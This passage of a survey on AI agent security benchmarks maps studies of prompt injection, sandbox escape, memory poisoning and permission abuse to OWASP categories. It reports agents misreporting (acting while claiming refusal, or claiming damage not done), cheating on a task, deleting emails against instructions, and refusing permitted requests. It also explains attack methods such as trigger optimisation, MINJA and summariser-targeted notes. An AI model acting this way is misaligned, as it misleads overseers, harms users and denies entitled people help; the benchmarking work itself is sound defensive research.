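| Agent Security Bench, instructions in tool replies | GPT-4o: 62.5% | GPT-5.4: 43.2% |

Small changes in an attack's wording had large effects on the 2024 scores. AgentDojo's standard attack includes the names of the model and the user. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded about 23 per cent of the time when either name was wrong, compared with about 46 per cent for a version with no names. In InjecAgent, a stronger opening line with an order to ignore previous instructions doubled the success rate against GPT-4 but cut it from 11.4 to 3.4 per cent against Claude 2. Success also varied by application. Attacks in AgentDojo's Slack suite succeeded 92 per cent of the time, possibly because attackers there control much of what the tools return.

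AgentDojo remains a standard test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four applications. But the benchmark's original attack is now dated, as Debenedetti and colleagues expected. They called their attacks relatively simple and built the suite so that others could add stronger ones, including attacks fitted to a particular defence. In a coverage matrix, AgentDojo would get the same mark with its original attack as with a new one, so the cell should also name the attack.

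It is less clear why Agent Security Bench is still hard for a recent model. Its attack tool already sits in the agent's toolkit, where it looks as official as the rest, and any call to the tool counts as a success. Both features could keep the rate high. The suite also had a problem with weak agents from the start. Across the 13 models in the original study, agents completed only 29 per cent of tasks when nobody was attacking them, and one model, Mixtral-8x7B, completed none. Its attack success rate of 19 per cent was the lowest of all. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore added a combined score:

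net resilient performance = tasks completed without an attack × (1 − attack success rate)

Mixtral scores zero on this measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every task and 56.44 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, so it scores 1 × (1 − 0.5644), or about 0.44, the best result in the study. The formula stops a useless agent from looking safe, but a buyer who sees only 0.44 can't tell that more than half of the attacks worked.

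### Why goal hijack and tool misuse fill up together

Under the coding procedure described earlier, the typical case in AgentDojo or InjecAgent, like the injected bank transfer, counts once toward both ASI01 and ASI02. This coding, like the others in this section, is an interpretation of OWASP's definitions.

Agent Security Bench fits ASI02 less well because the attacker supplies the tool, for example by adding it to a public tool marketplace. OWASP's boundary rule places tools that were malicious from the start under the supply chain category (ASI04). On a strict reading, the benchmark's injection cases map to ASI01 and ASI04. Someone who looked only at the scorer, which records a harmful tool call, would probably have chosen ASI02.

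The scorers in all three suites check for the harmful action and treat it as evidence of a hijack, which works when the attack succeeds completely but can miss a partial hijack. One AgentDojo attack asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, because the agent often did only one of the two. In those runs, the agent had at least partly abandoned the user's goal for the attacker's, but AgentDojo scored the attack as a failure.

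A defence can also lower the attack success rate without making the agent harder to hijack. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter that has the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, keeps the tool for reading them but loses the one for sending them. Attack success fell to 7.5 per cent. The planted instruction may be as persuasive as before, but the agent no longer has the tools to carry it out, so the improvement belongs mostly under ASI02. The filter can't help in the 17 per cent of cases where the user's task needs every tool the attacker needs. A company whose agents mostly do that kind of work would benefit much less than the 7.5 per cent figure suggests.

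*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) extends AgentDojo's banking suite to test for leaks of any data the agent saw while doing its task. AgentDojo's own leak cases concern data that the attacker's planted text points to, such as a security code in an email. Requests for a password alone failed against every model but one, while requests for other personal data succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93 per cent of the time. When the planted text asked for a password along with an address or a balance, agents often withheld the password but handed over the rest. They had accepted the attacker's goal but refused one use of a tool, and the scorer counted any leak as a successful attack. These models are old, but the design can still separate goal hijack from tool misuse.

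Some attacks would fill only the ASI01 column. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing with hidden text that makes the agent always recommend that hotel. The agent calls no harmful tool and changes nothing in anyone's account, but the user gets the attacker's answer. A case would fill only the ASI02 column if a tool did damage without anyone hijacking the agent.

### Tool misuse with no attacker

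Two summaries of OWASP's second category, ASI02, include tool misuse caused by attackers and by users' vague requests. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes ASI02 as misuse through unsafe chaining of tools, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the causes as ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs.

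Goal hijack and tool misuse are different failures and need different remedies. Suppose an agent with access to a shared drive deletes a folder of contracts. If a planted comment told it to, a filter on incoming text might have prevented the loss. If the user had written "tidy this up", there was no malicious text to filter, and the agent should have asked what the user meant or moved the folder somewhere it could be recovered.

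Every security case in AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench has a planted instruction. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench also run tasks with no attack, but those runs measure whether the agent finishes a well-specified job. A full ASI02 column built from these three suites would therefore not show how an agent handles a vague request. ToolEmu, an older benchmark, does test agents on underspecified instructions, using a language model to simulate the tools. InjecAgent took its tools from ToolEmu's collection of 330 but uses them only to test attacks.

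The *ASEval* framework (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It includes requests with no malicious content whose most natural reading leads to harm, such as a request to clean up a workspace that the agent takes as permission to delete files. It groups these with dangerous steps that someone has disguised among routine ones. A single success rate for that group would mix misunderstanding with manipulation, so anyone mapping the benchmark to OWASP's categories would have to sort the cases by hand before crediting it with covering both kinds under ASI02. Tests of accidents under plainly harmless instructions mostly come from outside security research.

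### Code execution on working computers

None of AgentDojo's four applications lets an agent run code, although Debenedetti and colleagues name code execution as a possible result of an injection. To test ASI05, a researcher has to give the agent a command line in an environment where it can safely do damage. Two 2026 projects did this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands, edits files and installs add-on skills on its user's computer.

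Ma and colleagues generated 742 harmless conversations between a user and an agent and altered them to produce 1,512 risky ones. About half of the risky cases use techniques that already worked on chatbots, such as role play. The rest exploit differences between agents and chatbots, for instance by spreading a harmful goal over several turns so that no single message looks suspicious. Each case starts in a fresh container, an isolated copy of a working system, and runs three times. A language model reads the full record of each run and judges whether the agent did the harmful thing. On 200 runs that people had labelled separately, its verdict differed from theirs in seven.

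The most striking result is for sandbox escape, in which the agent accesses files outside its permitted part of the file system. The agent-specific tests triggered it in 68.8 per cent of cases, averaged over eleven models. This figure excludes the chatbot techniques and includes every case in which the agent escaped in at least one of three runs. The rate for a single run must be lower, between 23 and 69 per cent.

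For the agent-specific tests as a whole, the published figures allow a more exact calculation. Ma and colleagues give the share of cases with at least one, at least two and all three runs triggered, which are 47.4, 34.1 and 21.8 per cent. A case with two bad runs is in the first two of these shares but not the third, so adding the shares gives the average number of bad runs per case, and dividing by three gives the rate per run:

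(47.4 + 34.1 + 21.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 34.4 per cent

The same calculation for the chatbot techniques gives about 15.5 per cent. So the tests designed for agents are roughly twice as effective on either measure, but a headline rate that counts success in at least one of three tries makes every agent look worse than a single try would. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the attacker can retry without penalty, because such an attacker only has to succeed once.

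Sandbox escape fits ASI05 reasonably well, since Microsoft's summary of the category mentions escape along with unintended execution and compromise. However, an agent can read a file outside its folder with an ordinary tool, without running any injected code. ASEval's cases of dangerous command execution fit the category better. In those cases, with the chatbot techniques, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 almost never ran the dangerous command, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model ran it in 37.5 per cent of cases.

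#### Checking the machine as well as the reply

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Agent Security Bench, put more effort into the scorer in *LITMUS*. They wrote 117 dangerous requests, drawing on published vulnerabilities, security testers' reports and drafts by language models, and made six more versions of each, for a total of 819 cases. The agent runs on an Ubuntu machine. After each conversation, one program inspects the machine, and separate judges decide what the agent said it did and what it actually did. Another program then restores the machine so damage from one test can't affect the next.

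The table shows results for the 117 plain requests and for the 23 of them that involve running code. The last two columns also refer to those 23.

| Model | Dangerous action done, all requests | Done, code execution | Claimed but not done | Refused but done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 72% | 62% | 3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 70% | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58% | 49% | 12% | 7% |
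| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 47% | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 56% | 54% | 9% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 40% | 4% | 0% |

With only 23 requests, the code execution figures varied by as much as 12 percentage points between repetitions, so most of the differences between neighbouring models mean little. The last two columns are more useful. In about one in fourteen of its code execution runs, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out an action and then told the user it would not do it. A scorer that read only the reply would have marked those runs as safe, and would have marked as unsafe the larger number of runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have done the damage. A benchmark for ASI05 therefore needs to inspect the machine. This inspection seems dependable, since its verdicts differed from those of human annotators in only 2 per cent of 351 cases.

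The high rates are harder to interpret as a measure of danger. One of the example requests is to stop the service that allows remote logins, which an administrator might well ask for routinely. If the agent asks whether the user is sure, the simulated user answers yes, so an agent that confirms the request and then obeys the machine's owner counts as a failure. Some of the 41 to 72 per cent probably reflects willingness to do system administration.

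Like AgentHarm's harmful requests, the 117 plain requests don't qualify for ASI01. They can qualify for ASI05, because the evidence rule for that code in *The Agent Incident Registry* applies regardless of who wanted the command to run. Nearly half of ASEval's risky cases also don't qualify for ASI01, because the harmful content arrives in a single message from the user. Both benchmarks cover ASI05 more convincingly than ASI01.

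#### Two findings about planted instructions that disagree

LITMUS also has versions in which the dangerous instruction is in a file or on a web page. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested two models on these versions, which succeeded more often than the plain requests, and they conclude that agents are more vulnerable to instructions that arrive through outside content. Ma and colleagues found the opposite across eleven models, where harmful content triggered a failure in 13.6 per cent of cases when it came in a single tool response, 40.9 per cent when it came in a single user message and 51.3 per cent when it was spread over several turns.

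ASEval and LITMUS both used OpenClaw, but in different versions. The most likely explanation for their different results is who directs the agent to the planted text. In ASEval's single-response cases, the user's messages are all harmless, and OpenClaw adds warnings to tool output. In LITMUS, the dangerous instruction is hidden in a file or page for the agent to retrieve and execute, so the agent may treat it as part of the user's request. If so, ASEval's 13.6 per cent is the better guide to ASI01, where an outsider works against an honest user, and is the figure to compare with results from the old injection suites. It counts a case as a failure if any of three runs goes wrong, and it covers many kinds of harm besides code execution.

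### Variants that the suites leave out

OWASP's three categories cover more than planted instructions. ASI01 covers poisoned content of any kind, including false statements that contain no instruction, such as an invented safety warning that makes an agent cancel an order. But AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench all use planted instructions. For ASI05, TechRepublic's summary includes agents that generate unsafe code themselves and run it without isolation or review. An agent that writes a careless clean-up script and wipes a disk would qualify. Nearly all the risky cases in ASEval and LITMUS, however, start with a harmful request from someone else.

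InjecAgent and AgentDojo partly cover two of the other causes listed under ASI02. InjecAgent's data theft cases involve unsafe chaining, because the agent combines a tool for reading with a tool for sending. AgentDojo involves excess privilege, because its workspace agent has 24 tools however few the task requires. But neither suite varies these features in its standard cases, so a high score can't be traced to them.

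The clearest omission is the over-use of costly services. Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues write in *OWASP ASI02*, a post for the AI evaluation company Galileo, that OWASP calls one form of this "loop amplification", where an agent repeats tool calls over and over. Their example is a Taco Bell ordering agent that accepted an order for 18,000 glasses of water. If they have OWASP's wording right, a test that runs up an agent's bill through repeated tool calls counts towards ASI02 as well as T4, even though the Top 10 has no separate category for resource exhaustion.

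A benchmark could adopt an existing version of this attack. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026) describes 14 malicious tools on three MCP servers that are mixed in with normal tools and lead the agent to repeat or needlessly refine its work. Each call looks reasonable by itself. In the worst case, the agent used 142.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Telling the model to be concise didn't reliably prevent the loops. Because the attacker supplies the tools, a test case based on this attack would also fall under ASI04.

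AgentDojo's scorer would have trouble detecting this attack. It compares the state of the application with the user's goal and the attacker's, and an agent can satisfy the user and send nothing to anyone while using a hundred times the normal resources. Agent Security Bench checks whether an agent calls an attacker's tool but not how many times. ASEval has a category for resource exhaustion, and six of the 117 LITMUS requests concern denial of service, so the newer benchmarks do cover the threat to some extent. Researchers could add it to the older suites by running each user task once without the malicious tools, recording the calls, tokens and time it takes, and failing any attacked run that exceeds those figures by a margin fixed in advance.

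## Memory poisoning

In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a planted instruction can only take effect within one session. Memory poisoning (T1 on OWASP's older list, ASI06 in the Top 10) can last longer, because the attacker corrupts something the agent stores and the stored content changes what the agent does later. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices copied to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference could leak every later invoice, even when the email is no longer in its context.

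*Bad Memory* compares memory poisoning to stored cross-site scripting, where a website keeps an attacker's code and delivers it to later visitors. The comparison is limited because a website returns the stored code unchanged. An agent may shorten or rewrite the attacker's text, or never retrieve it, so getting text into memory is only part of an attack.

### What a test has to include

A true test of memory poisoning needs four things:

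- **A write.** The agent or its memory software saves the attacker's content in the course of ordinary work.
- **A break.** The session ends and the next one starts with a fresh context, so the content can return only through memory.
- **A retrieval.** A later task brings the content back.
- **A change in behaviour.** The scorer checks whether the agent then does what the attacker wanted.

MemoryDojo has all four and measures each stage separately. Yang and colleagues chained AgentDojo's tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions and ran them with five open-source memory systems. The attacker's text appears once, in a tool's reply, usually in the first session. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences that stay within one application.

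| Memory system | Attack worked in the first session | Text saved to memory | Text retrieved in later tasks | Attack worked in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

A single-session test would have found almost no difference between the five systems. The later tasks separate them clearly, and a simple product explains most of the gap:

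later tasks affected = share that retrieve the text × share of those in which the agent acts on it

The chance that the agent retrieves the injected text and then obeys it is 0.898 × 0.234 ≈ 0.21 for A-MEM and 0.334 × 0.232 ≈ 0.078 for Graphiti. Once the agent had retrieved the text, it was about equally likely to obey it with either system. Graphiti was safer because its search usually returned extracted facts that left the text out.

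Single-session scores can make an attack look weaker when it has become more effective over later tasks. When a language model rewrote the attacker's text to suit Mem0, the success rate fell from 21.0 to 9.7 per cent in the first session but rose from 7.9 to 21.0 per cent in later tasks.

The attack's success also depends on how much is already in memory. In sequences that mixed applications, the rewritten attack worked in about 15 per cent of later tasks with Letta, but it never worked after the researchers filled Letta's memory with around 50 harmless conversations. With Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of such sequences, although it affected only 5 per cent of individual tasks. Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate the danger if they start with an empty memory, or understate it if they report only a rate per task.

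MemoryDojo has 155 sequences but only four attacker goals, one for each application, and the poison always arrives in a tool's reply. In the main experiments, GPT-5.6-Luna was both the agent and the judge.

### Earlier benchmarks against the four conditions

#### AgentPoison

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents that look up past requests and their solutions before acting. The agent's software turns each request into a list of numbers, which acts as a position in space, and retrieves the records closest to the new request. The attacker searches for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region, where only poisoned records are waiting. The search minimises

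uniqueness loss + λ × compactness loss

The uniqueness loss falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary ones, and the compactness loss falls as the requests with the trigger cluster together. λ sets the balance between the two losses. The trigger must also read naturally and cause the harmful action, such as a driving agent stopping suddenly.

In AgentPoison, with less than 0.1 per cent of records poisoned, the agents retrieved poisoned records 82 per cent of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The abstract gives an average success rate above 80 per cent, which later surveys tend to repeat. These results are now mainly of historical interest. AgentPoison tests retrieval and behaviour but not whether an attacker can get an agent to save poisoned records, because the attacker puts them directly into the store. Such direct access is realistic for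 a knowledge base that anyone can edit, but much less so for an assistant's private memory. The attacker also has to get the trigger into a later request.

#### MINJA

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need for direct access by using ordinary queries. For example, a medical agent might keep one memory for all its users. The attacker asks about patient A and adds that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent reasons from this claim and saves both the question and its reasoning to memory. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the false claim each time, until the saved question looks normal but the saved reasoning still leads to patient B. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records as examples and looks up patient B instead.

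On agents built with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2 per cent of MINJA's attempts to inject a record succeeded, and 76.8 per cent of its attacks did. MINJA comes close to meeting all four conditions, since the agent creates the record itself and a different user's later query triggers the harm. However, its design assumes that users share a memory and that the agent decides what to save based on feedback from the user, who is the attacker. The injection rate would probably be lower for an assistant that keeps each customer's memory separate.

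#### BackdoorAgent and AgentLAB

BackdoorAgent plants triggers at the planning, memory and tool stages of an agent's work. Li and colleagues report that triggers planted in memory persisted 77.97 per cent of the time. This figure doesn't measure harm, and a trigger can persist through the stages of one task without lasting into the next session. On that figure alone, BackdoorAgent doesn't meet the second or fourth condition.

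AgentLAB tests agents against long attacks, with 644 test cases in 28 environments. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 about 70 per cent of the time on average. That average covers five attack families, of which memory poisoning is only one (another gradually shifts the agent's objective), so it can't serve as a score for ASI06. An ASI06 score would need the results for the memory cases alone.

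#### Bad Memory

*Bad Memory* tests the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, whose memory consists of text files in the user's workspace. The researchers planted one of three rules in these files: print the user's private key, install an outdated package with known security holes, or recommend a particular credit card. They then ran a task that could trigger the rule, an unrelated task, and a second task that could trigger it. The table gives averages over the three rules, with ten trials of each.

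| Model | Attack succeeded | Rule still in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Opus often recognised a malicious rule and refused to follow it, but left it in the file and asked the user whether to delete it. A weaker model that later opened the same workspace could still obey the rule. GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but it moved the installation instruction into a file that loads at the start of every session. A scorer that checked only for the installation would have missed this.

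Poison can also spread beyond the memory file. Haiku added the key-printing code in 60 per cent of first attempts and 100 per cent of second attempts, apparently because it found its own earlier code in the project and treated it as normal practice. These rates come from only ten trials, though, and the same first attempt succeeded 80 per cent of the time in another series.

*Bad Memory* does not test whether an attacker can get instructions into an agent's memory. In early trials, the researchers couldn't easily get the agents to copy outside instructions into their own memory files, so they assumed that the instructions were already there. In MemoryDojo, by contrast, four of the five systems saved the attacker's text almost every time, probably because its memory software processes a record of every session automatically, while a coding agent has to decide to edit a file it trusts. A company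 needs to know which kind of memory its system uses before applying either result.

### Why seven benchmarks still left gaps

Li and colleagues credit seven benchmarks with primary coverage of memory. One, Agent Security Bench, is broader, and the other six are devoted to memory (AgentPoison, MINJA, BackdoorAgent, AgentLAB, PoisonedRAG and SafeRAG). All six rely on an outside attacker, run in a sandbox and score single actions, and four of them don't measure whether the agent remains useful.

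Scoring single actions suits this threat poorly, because a poisoned preference can do a little harm many times. PoisonedRAG and SafeRAG test corrupted document collections, not memories that an agent writes for itself. In PoisonedRAG, five planted texts among millions produced the attacker's chosen answer in 91 to 99 per cent of cases. That is a serious weakness in retrieval, but the test doesn't measure what an assistant would save to memory from a hostile email.

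Newer benchmarks fill some of these gaps. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) introduces MPBench, which scores writing to memory and retrieval from it separately. It tests two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, but with only one language model. *MemPoison* (2026) varies what the attacker stores: a fact, an instruction, a preference or a record of the agent's current state. Its 900 cases come from 100 basic scenarios, each tested at three levels of difficulty and through three routes into memory. Some cases split the attack into several entries that look harmless until the agent retrieves them together, so a filter that checks each entry as it arrives could pass them all.

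### When a summary drops a safety instruction

Stored context can also go wrong without an attacker. When a session approaches the limit of what a model can read at once, the agent's software usually replaces the history with a summary, which is called context compaction. If the user said "don't delete anything until I confirm" and the summary omits it, the agent carries on without that rule. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent began deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Li and colleagues cite this as an example of compaction loss. As of March 2026 they had found no benchmark that tested for it, but at least three studies have tested for it since.

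In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a policy, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by harmless work and then a request that would break the policy. Across seven models, agents never broke the policy while they could see the full history. After the history was compacted into a summary, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs. Losing the policy seems to be the cause. In a check on five of the models, which included some runs under attack, agents broke the policy in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38 per cent of the 315 where it didn't.

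The model that writes the summary matters as much as the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in about one of 15 runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in eight of 15 when it worked from DeepSeek's. A benchmark result should therefore name both models. It should also give the length of the summary, because cutting it from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7 to 28 per cent. Chen deliberately set a tight limit, so the headline 30 per cent is not an estimate for agents with longer summaries.

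*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on Yue's inbox. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 per cent), compared with two of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

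The evidence is less certain on how often summaries lose such instructions in normal use. In Wang and colleagues' larger test suite, compaction preserved only 17 per cent of user instructions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries kept 81 per cent in 44 real coding sessions. The two studies counted different kinds of instructions. Wang and colleagues inserted theirs into long histories, many of them stitched together from separate conversations. In the coding sessions, more than a third of the instructions described features to build. Summaries lost only 6 per cent of those, but 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The 81 per cent figure is probably closer to what coding agents do, but it looks reassuring mainly because it includes instructions that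 have little to do with safety.

Salle and colleagues also gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary of the conversation omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. But the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why they began. Ordinary task scores don't reveal the loss, because an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files but can't recover a prohibition that existed only in the conversation.

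### Does a lost instruction count as ASI06?

OWASP's entry for ASI06 describes adversaries who corrupt stored context. Plain compaction loss involves no adversary, and the summary may be true but incomplete. The evidence rule in *The Agent Incident Registry* is broader because it doesn't mention an attacker. The replacement test described earlier also supports classifying compaction loss under ASI06. When Chen restored the missing policy to a GLM-5.1 summary, violations fell from 60 per cent to zero, so the summary was the decisive element.

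For a coverage matrix, OWASP's narrower wording is still the safer choice. Readers will take a mark under ASI06 to mean that someone has tested the agent against poisoned memory, which a test of summaries that drop instructions doesn't show. The remedies also differ. A filter on untrusted content can't restore a user's rule that the software discarded. In Chen's main tests, keeping the rule outside the summary and adding it back each time eliminated violations. Plain compaction loss therefore fits better as a no-adversary failure, coded ASI02 if the agent then misuses a legitimate tool. This is an interpretation, and a mapper who follows the registry's wording could reasonably disagree.

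ASI06 does apply if an attacker causes the loss, because this is deliberate corruption of stored context, even though the attacker removes something instead of adding it. Chen also tested documents containing a note that told the summariser to leave out "deprecated" compliance rules. Such a test needs a control without the note, because summaries lose rules anyway. Across the seven models, a fixed version of the note led to violations in 28 per cent of runs, slightly fewer than with compaction alone. Notes tailored to each of three models led to violations in 100, 85 and 65 per cent of runs, but the same kind of bulky document without any note produced 85, 40 and 40 per cent. The injected instruction accounts only for the difference of 15 to 45 percentage points.

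## Privilege compromise and tampered components

Most tests of memory poisoning assume that the agent has the right permissions and genuine tools. ASI03 and ASI04 cover attacks that make these assumptions false.

Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) combines two threats from the older list, Privilege Compromise (T3) and Identity Spoofing (T9). T3 includes cases where an agent inherits a role it shouldn't have. Version 1.1 of OWASP's threats document extends T9 to the theft of an agent's own account, such as a Microsoft Entra Agent ID. An attacker who steals that account can call a company's systems directly and bypass the guardrails in the agent's chat interface.

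Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers third-party components that are "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit", according to the security newsletter writer disesdi, who quotes the Top 10. Benchmarks with poisoned tools appeared in 2025. Tests that vary an agent's permissions are newer, and the main ones date from June 2026 or later.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. OWASP gives the example of an agent that can run database queries but doesn't check who is asking. An attacker with no access to a table can ask the agent to query it, and the database returns the data because the agent has access.

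In Sotiropoulos's example of the leaked GitHub token, authority also moves from one agent to another. Agents often reuse credentials found in their context, memory or tool replies, so a developer's assistant can pass its powerful token to a less privileged agent along with a task. If an attacker then instructs the less privileged agent, GitHub accepts the agent's request because the token is valid. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into the assistant, because nothing ties the token to the agent and task it was meant for.

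A test of privilege compromise needs two agents with different permissions, a credential that can pass between them, and a requester who lacks the authority. Most benchmarks have none of these. AgentDojo's banking agent, for example, works for one user and has the same 11 tools in every task. There is no other agent it could inherit authority from and no higher level of access it could gain. If an injected instruction makes it pay an attacker, it misuses a permission it already had, which counts as tool misuse (ASI02) under OWASP's boundary rules.

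These benchmarks also lack a record of what the user authorised. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise GitHub issues and update some documentation. A hidden instruction in one issue tells the agent to read the developer's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outsider. An ordinary injection benchmark would detect the leak but not that reading the credentials file was already outside the task, because nobody had declared which files the task required.

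### Ten benchmarks and eight missing measurements

*Clawed and Dangerous* is a review of security research on agents that outsiders can extend with new tools. The reviewers ran 14 search queries across leading conferences and academic databases, covering January 2023 to March 2026, and kept 50 papers. Ten of these were benchmark papers: BIPIA, InjecAgent, AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, ToolEmu, WASP, AgentDAM, WAInjectBench, SimPrivacy and AgentFuzzer. The reviewers then checked all ten against their own eight metrics for how well an agent platform controls its agents.

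| Metric | What it measures | Benchmarks that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability overreach rate | Whether tool use exceeds the declared scope | 0 of 10 |
| Revocation time to containment | How quickly withdrawing a permission stops the agent | 0 of 10 |
| Plan mutation coverage | Whether a changed plan needs fresh authorisation | 0 of 10 |
| Provenance completeness | Whether actions and memory entries have a verifiable source | 0 of 10 |
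| Operational audit breadth | How complete the audit records are | 0 of 10 |
| Mean time to recovery | How long recovery from an attack takes | 0 of 10 |
| Memory cross-session persistence | Whether poisoned memory lasts into later sessions | 1 of 10, in part |
| Agent efficiency under safeguards | Whether the agent stays useful with defences on | 3 of 10, in part |

The first three metrics are most relevant to ASI03. Chen and colleagues attribute the zero for overreach to the lack of permission manifests, which are machine-readable statements of what an agent or tool may do. A benchmark can include its own list of permissions and score against it, as later ones have done, so the paper's claim that nobody can measure overreach until manifests are standardised goes too far.

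The zeros are credible for these ten benchmarks, most of which have a single user and a fixed set of tools. They are weaker evidence about the whole field, because the ten leave out ADR-Bench, which has five attacks that abuse permissions, and all the benchmarks built around MCP. The reviewers also wrote the metrics, which describe whole platforms, although most of the benchmarks were designed to test models. One person did the coding, so the review has no measure of agreement between coders. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that a second person independently code a random fifth of the papers.

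### Tests that vary the agent's permissions

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the confused deputy. It has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm, where only the head of strategy can access personnel files and only a client's own team can see that client's documents. The scenarios in each pair have the same request, document and target, and differ only in one fact about authorisation, so the agent should act in one and refuse in the other.

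The pairs form three groups of 45:

- In the confused deputy group, the user either has or lacks permission for the request.
- In the source group, the request comes from a document. Either a colleague whose identity the system has verified wrote it, or an outsider it couldn't verify did.
- In the scope group, a verified colleague's document asks for an action that the session's permissions either allow or don't.

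A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Siu and colleagues tested ten models with different amounts of information. A source label shows who wrote each tool result and whether the system verified that author. A permission list shows what the session allows. The table gives the share of pairs with each result.

| Information given | Both halves right | Acted in neither half | Acted in both halves | Acted only when it should have refused |
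|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 34.4% | 55.2% | 4.7% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 34.3% | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| Permission list | 45.9% | 37.4% | 15.1% | 1.6% |
| Both | 49.3% | 36.2% | 13.6% | 0.9% |

The first row is weak evidence of the models' judgement, because the two halves look identical to them without the extra information about authorisation. The share of forbidden requests that the models carried out (the sum of the last two columns) falls from 59.9 per cent with no information to 14.5 per cent with both kinds. The share of permitted requests they completed (the sum of "both halves right" and "acted in both halves") rises only from 61.0 to 62.9 per cent.

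In an audit of 500 failures on permitted requests, 22 per cent were refusals because the material, such as personnel data, seemed sensitive, even though the user had access to it. The test's five-turn limit also caused some failures. Without those, the completion rate with both kinds of information would be 66.7 per cent.

A benchmark that scored only refusals of forbidden requests would rank GPT-5.4 near the top and would not show how often it turned away people who were entitled to help. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 was one of four models that refused 98 to 100 per cent of forbidden requests but completed only 33 to 61 per cent of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79 per cent of permitted requests and refused only 32 per cent of forbidden ones.

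A company could have software check permissions before each tool call instead of relying on the model. Siu and colleagues calculated that a perfect check, one that blocks every forbidden call, would raise the share of pairs with both halves right to only 63 per cent, because a check can't make a model carry out a permitted action. Even that figure is optimistic for the source group, since the check would have to know which document had prompted each call.

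The confused deputy and scope groups seem to fit OWASP's definition of ASI03, and the source group seems to fit ASI01. If this interpretation is right, 90 of the 135 pairs test ASI03, which the ten older benchmarks missed. In a smaller experiment relevant to T9, Siu and colleagues planted false source labels or false grants of permission in documents, and the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never followed them, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants.

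SudoBench also audits four related agent programs: OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SecLawAI and IronClaw. None of them gives the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions, and the audit found no check that compares a tool call with what the user may do. OpenClaw's security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. The older benchmarks' single user and fixed permissions are therefore fairly realistic for a personal assistant, but much less so for an agent that a department shares.

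#### Choosing a tool with too much power

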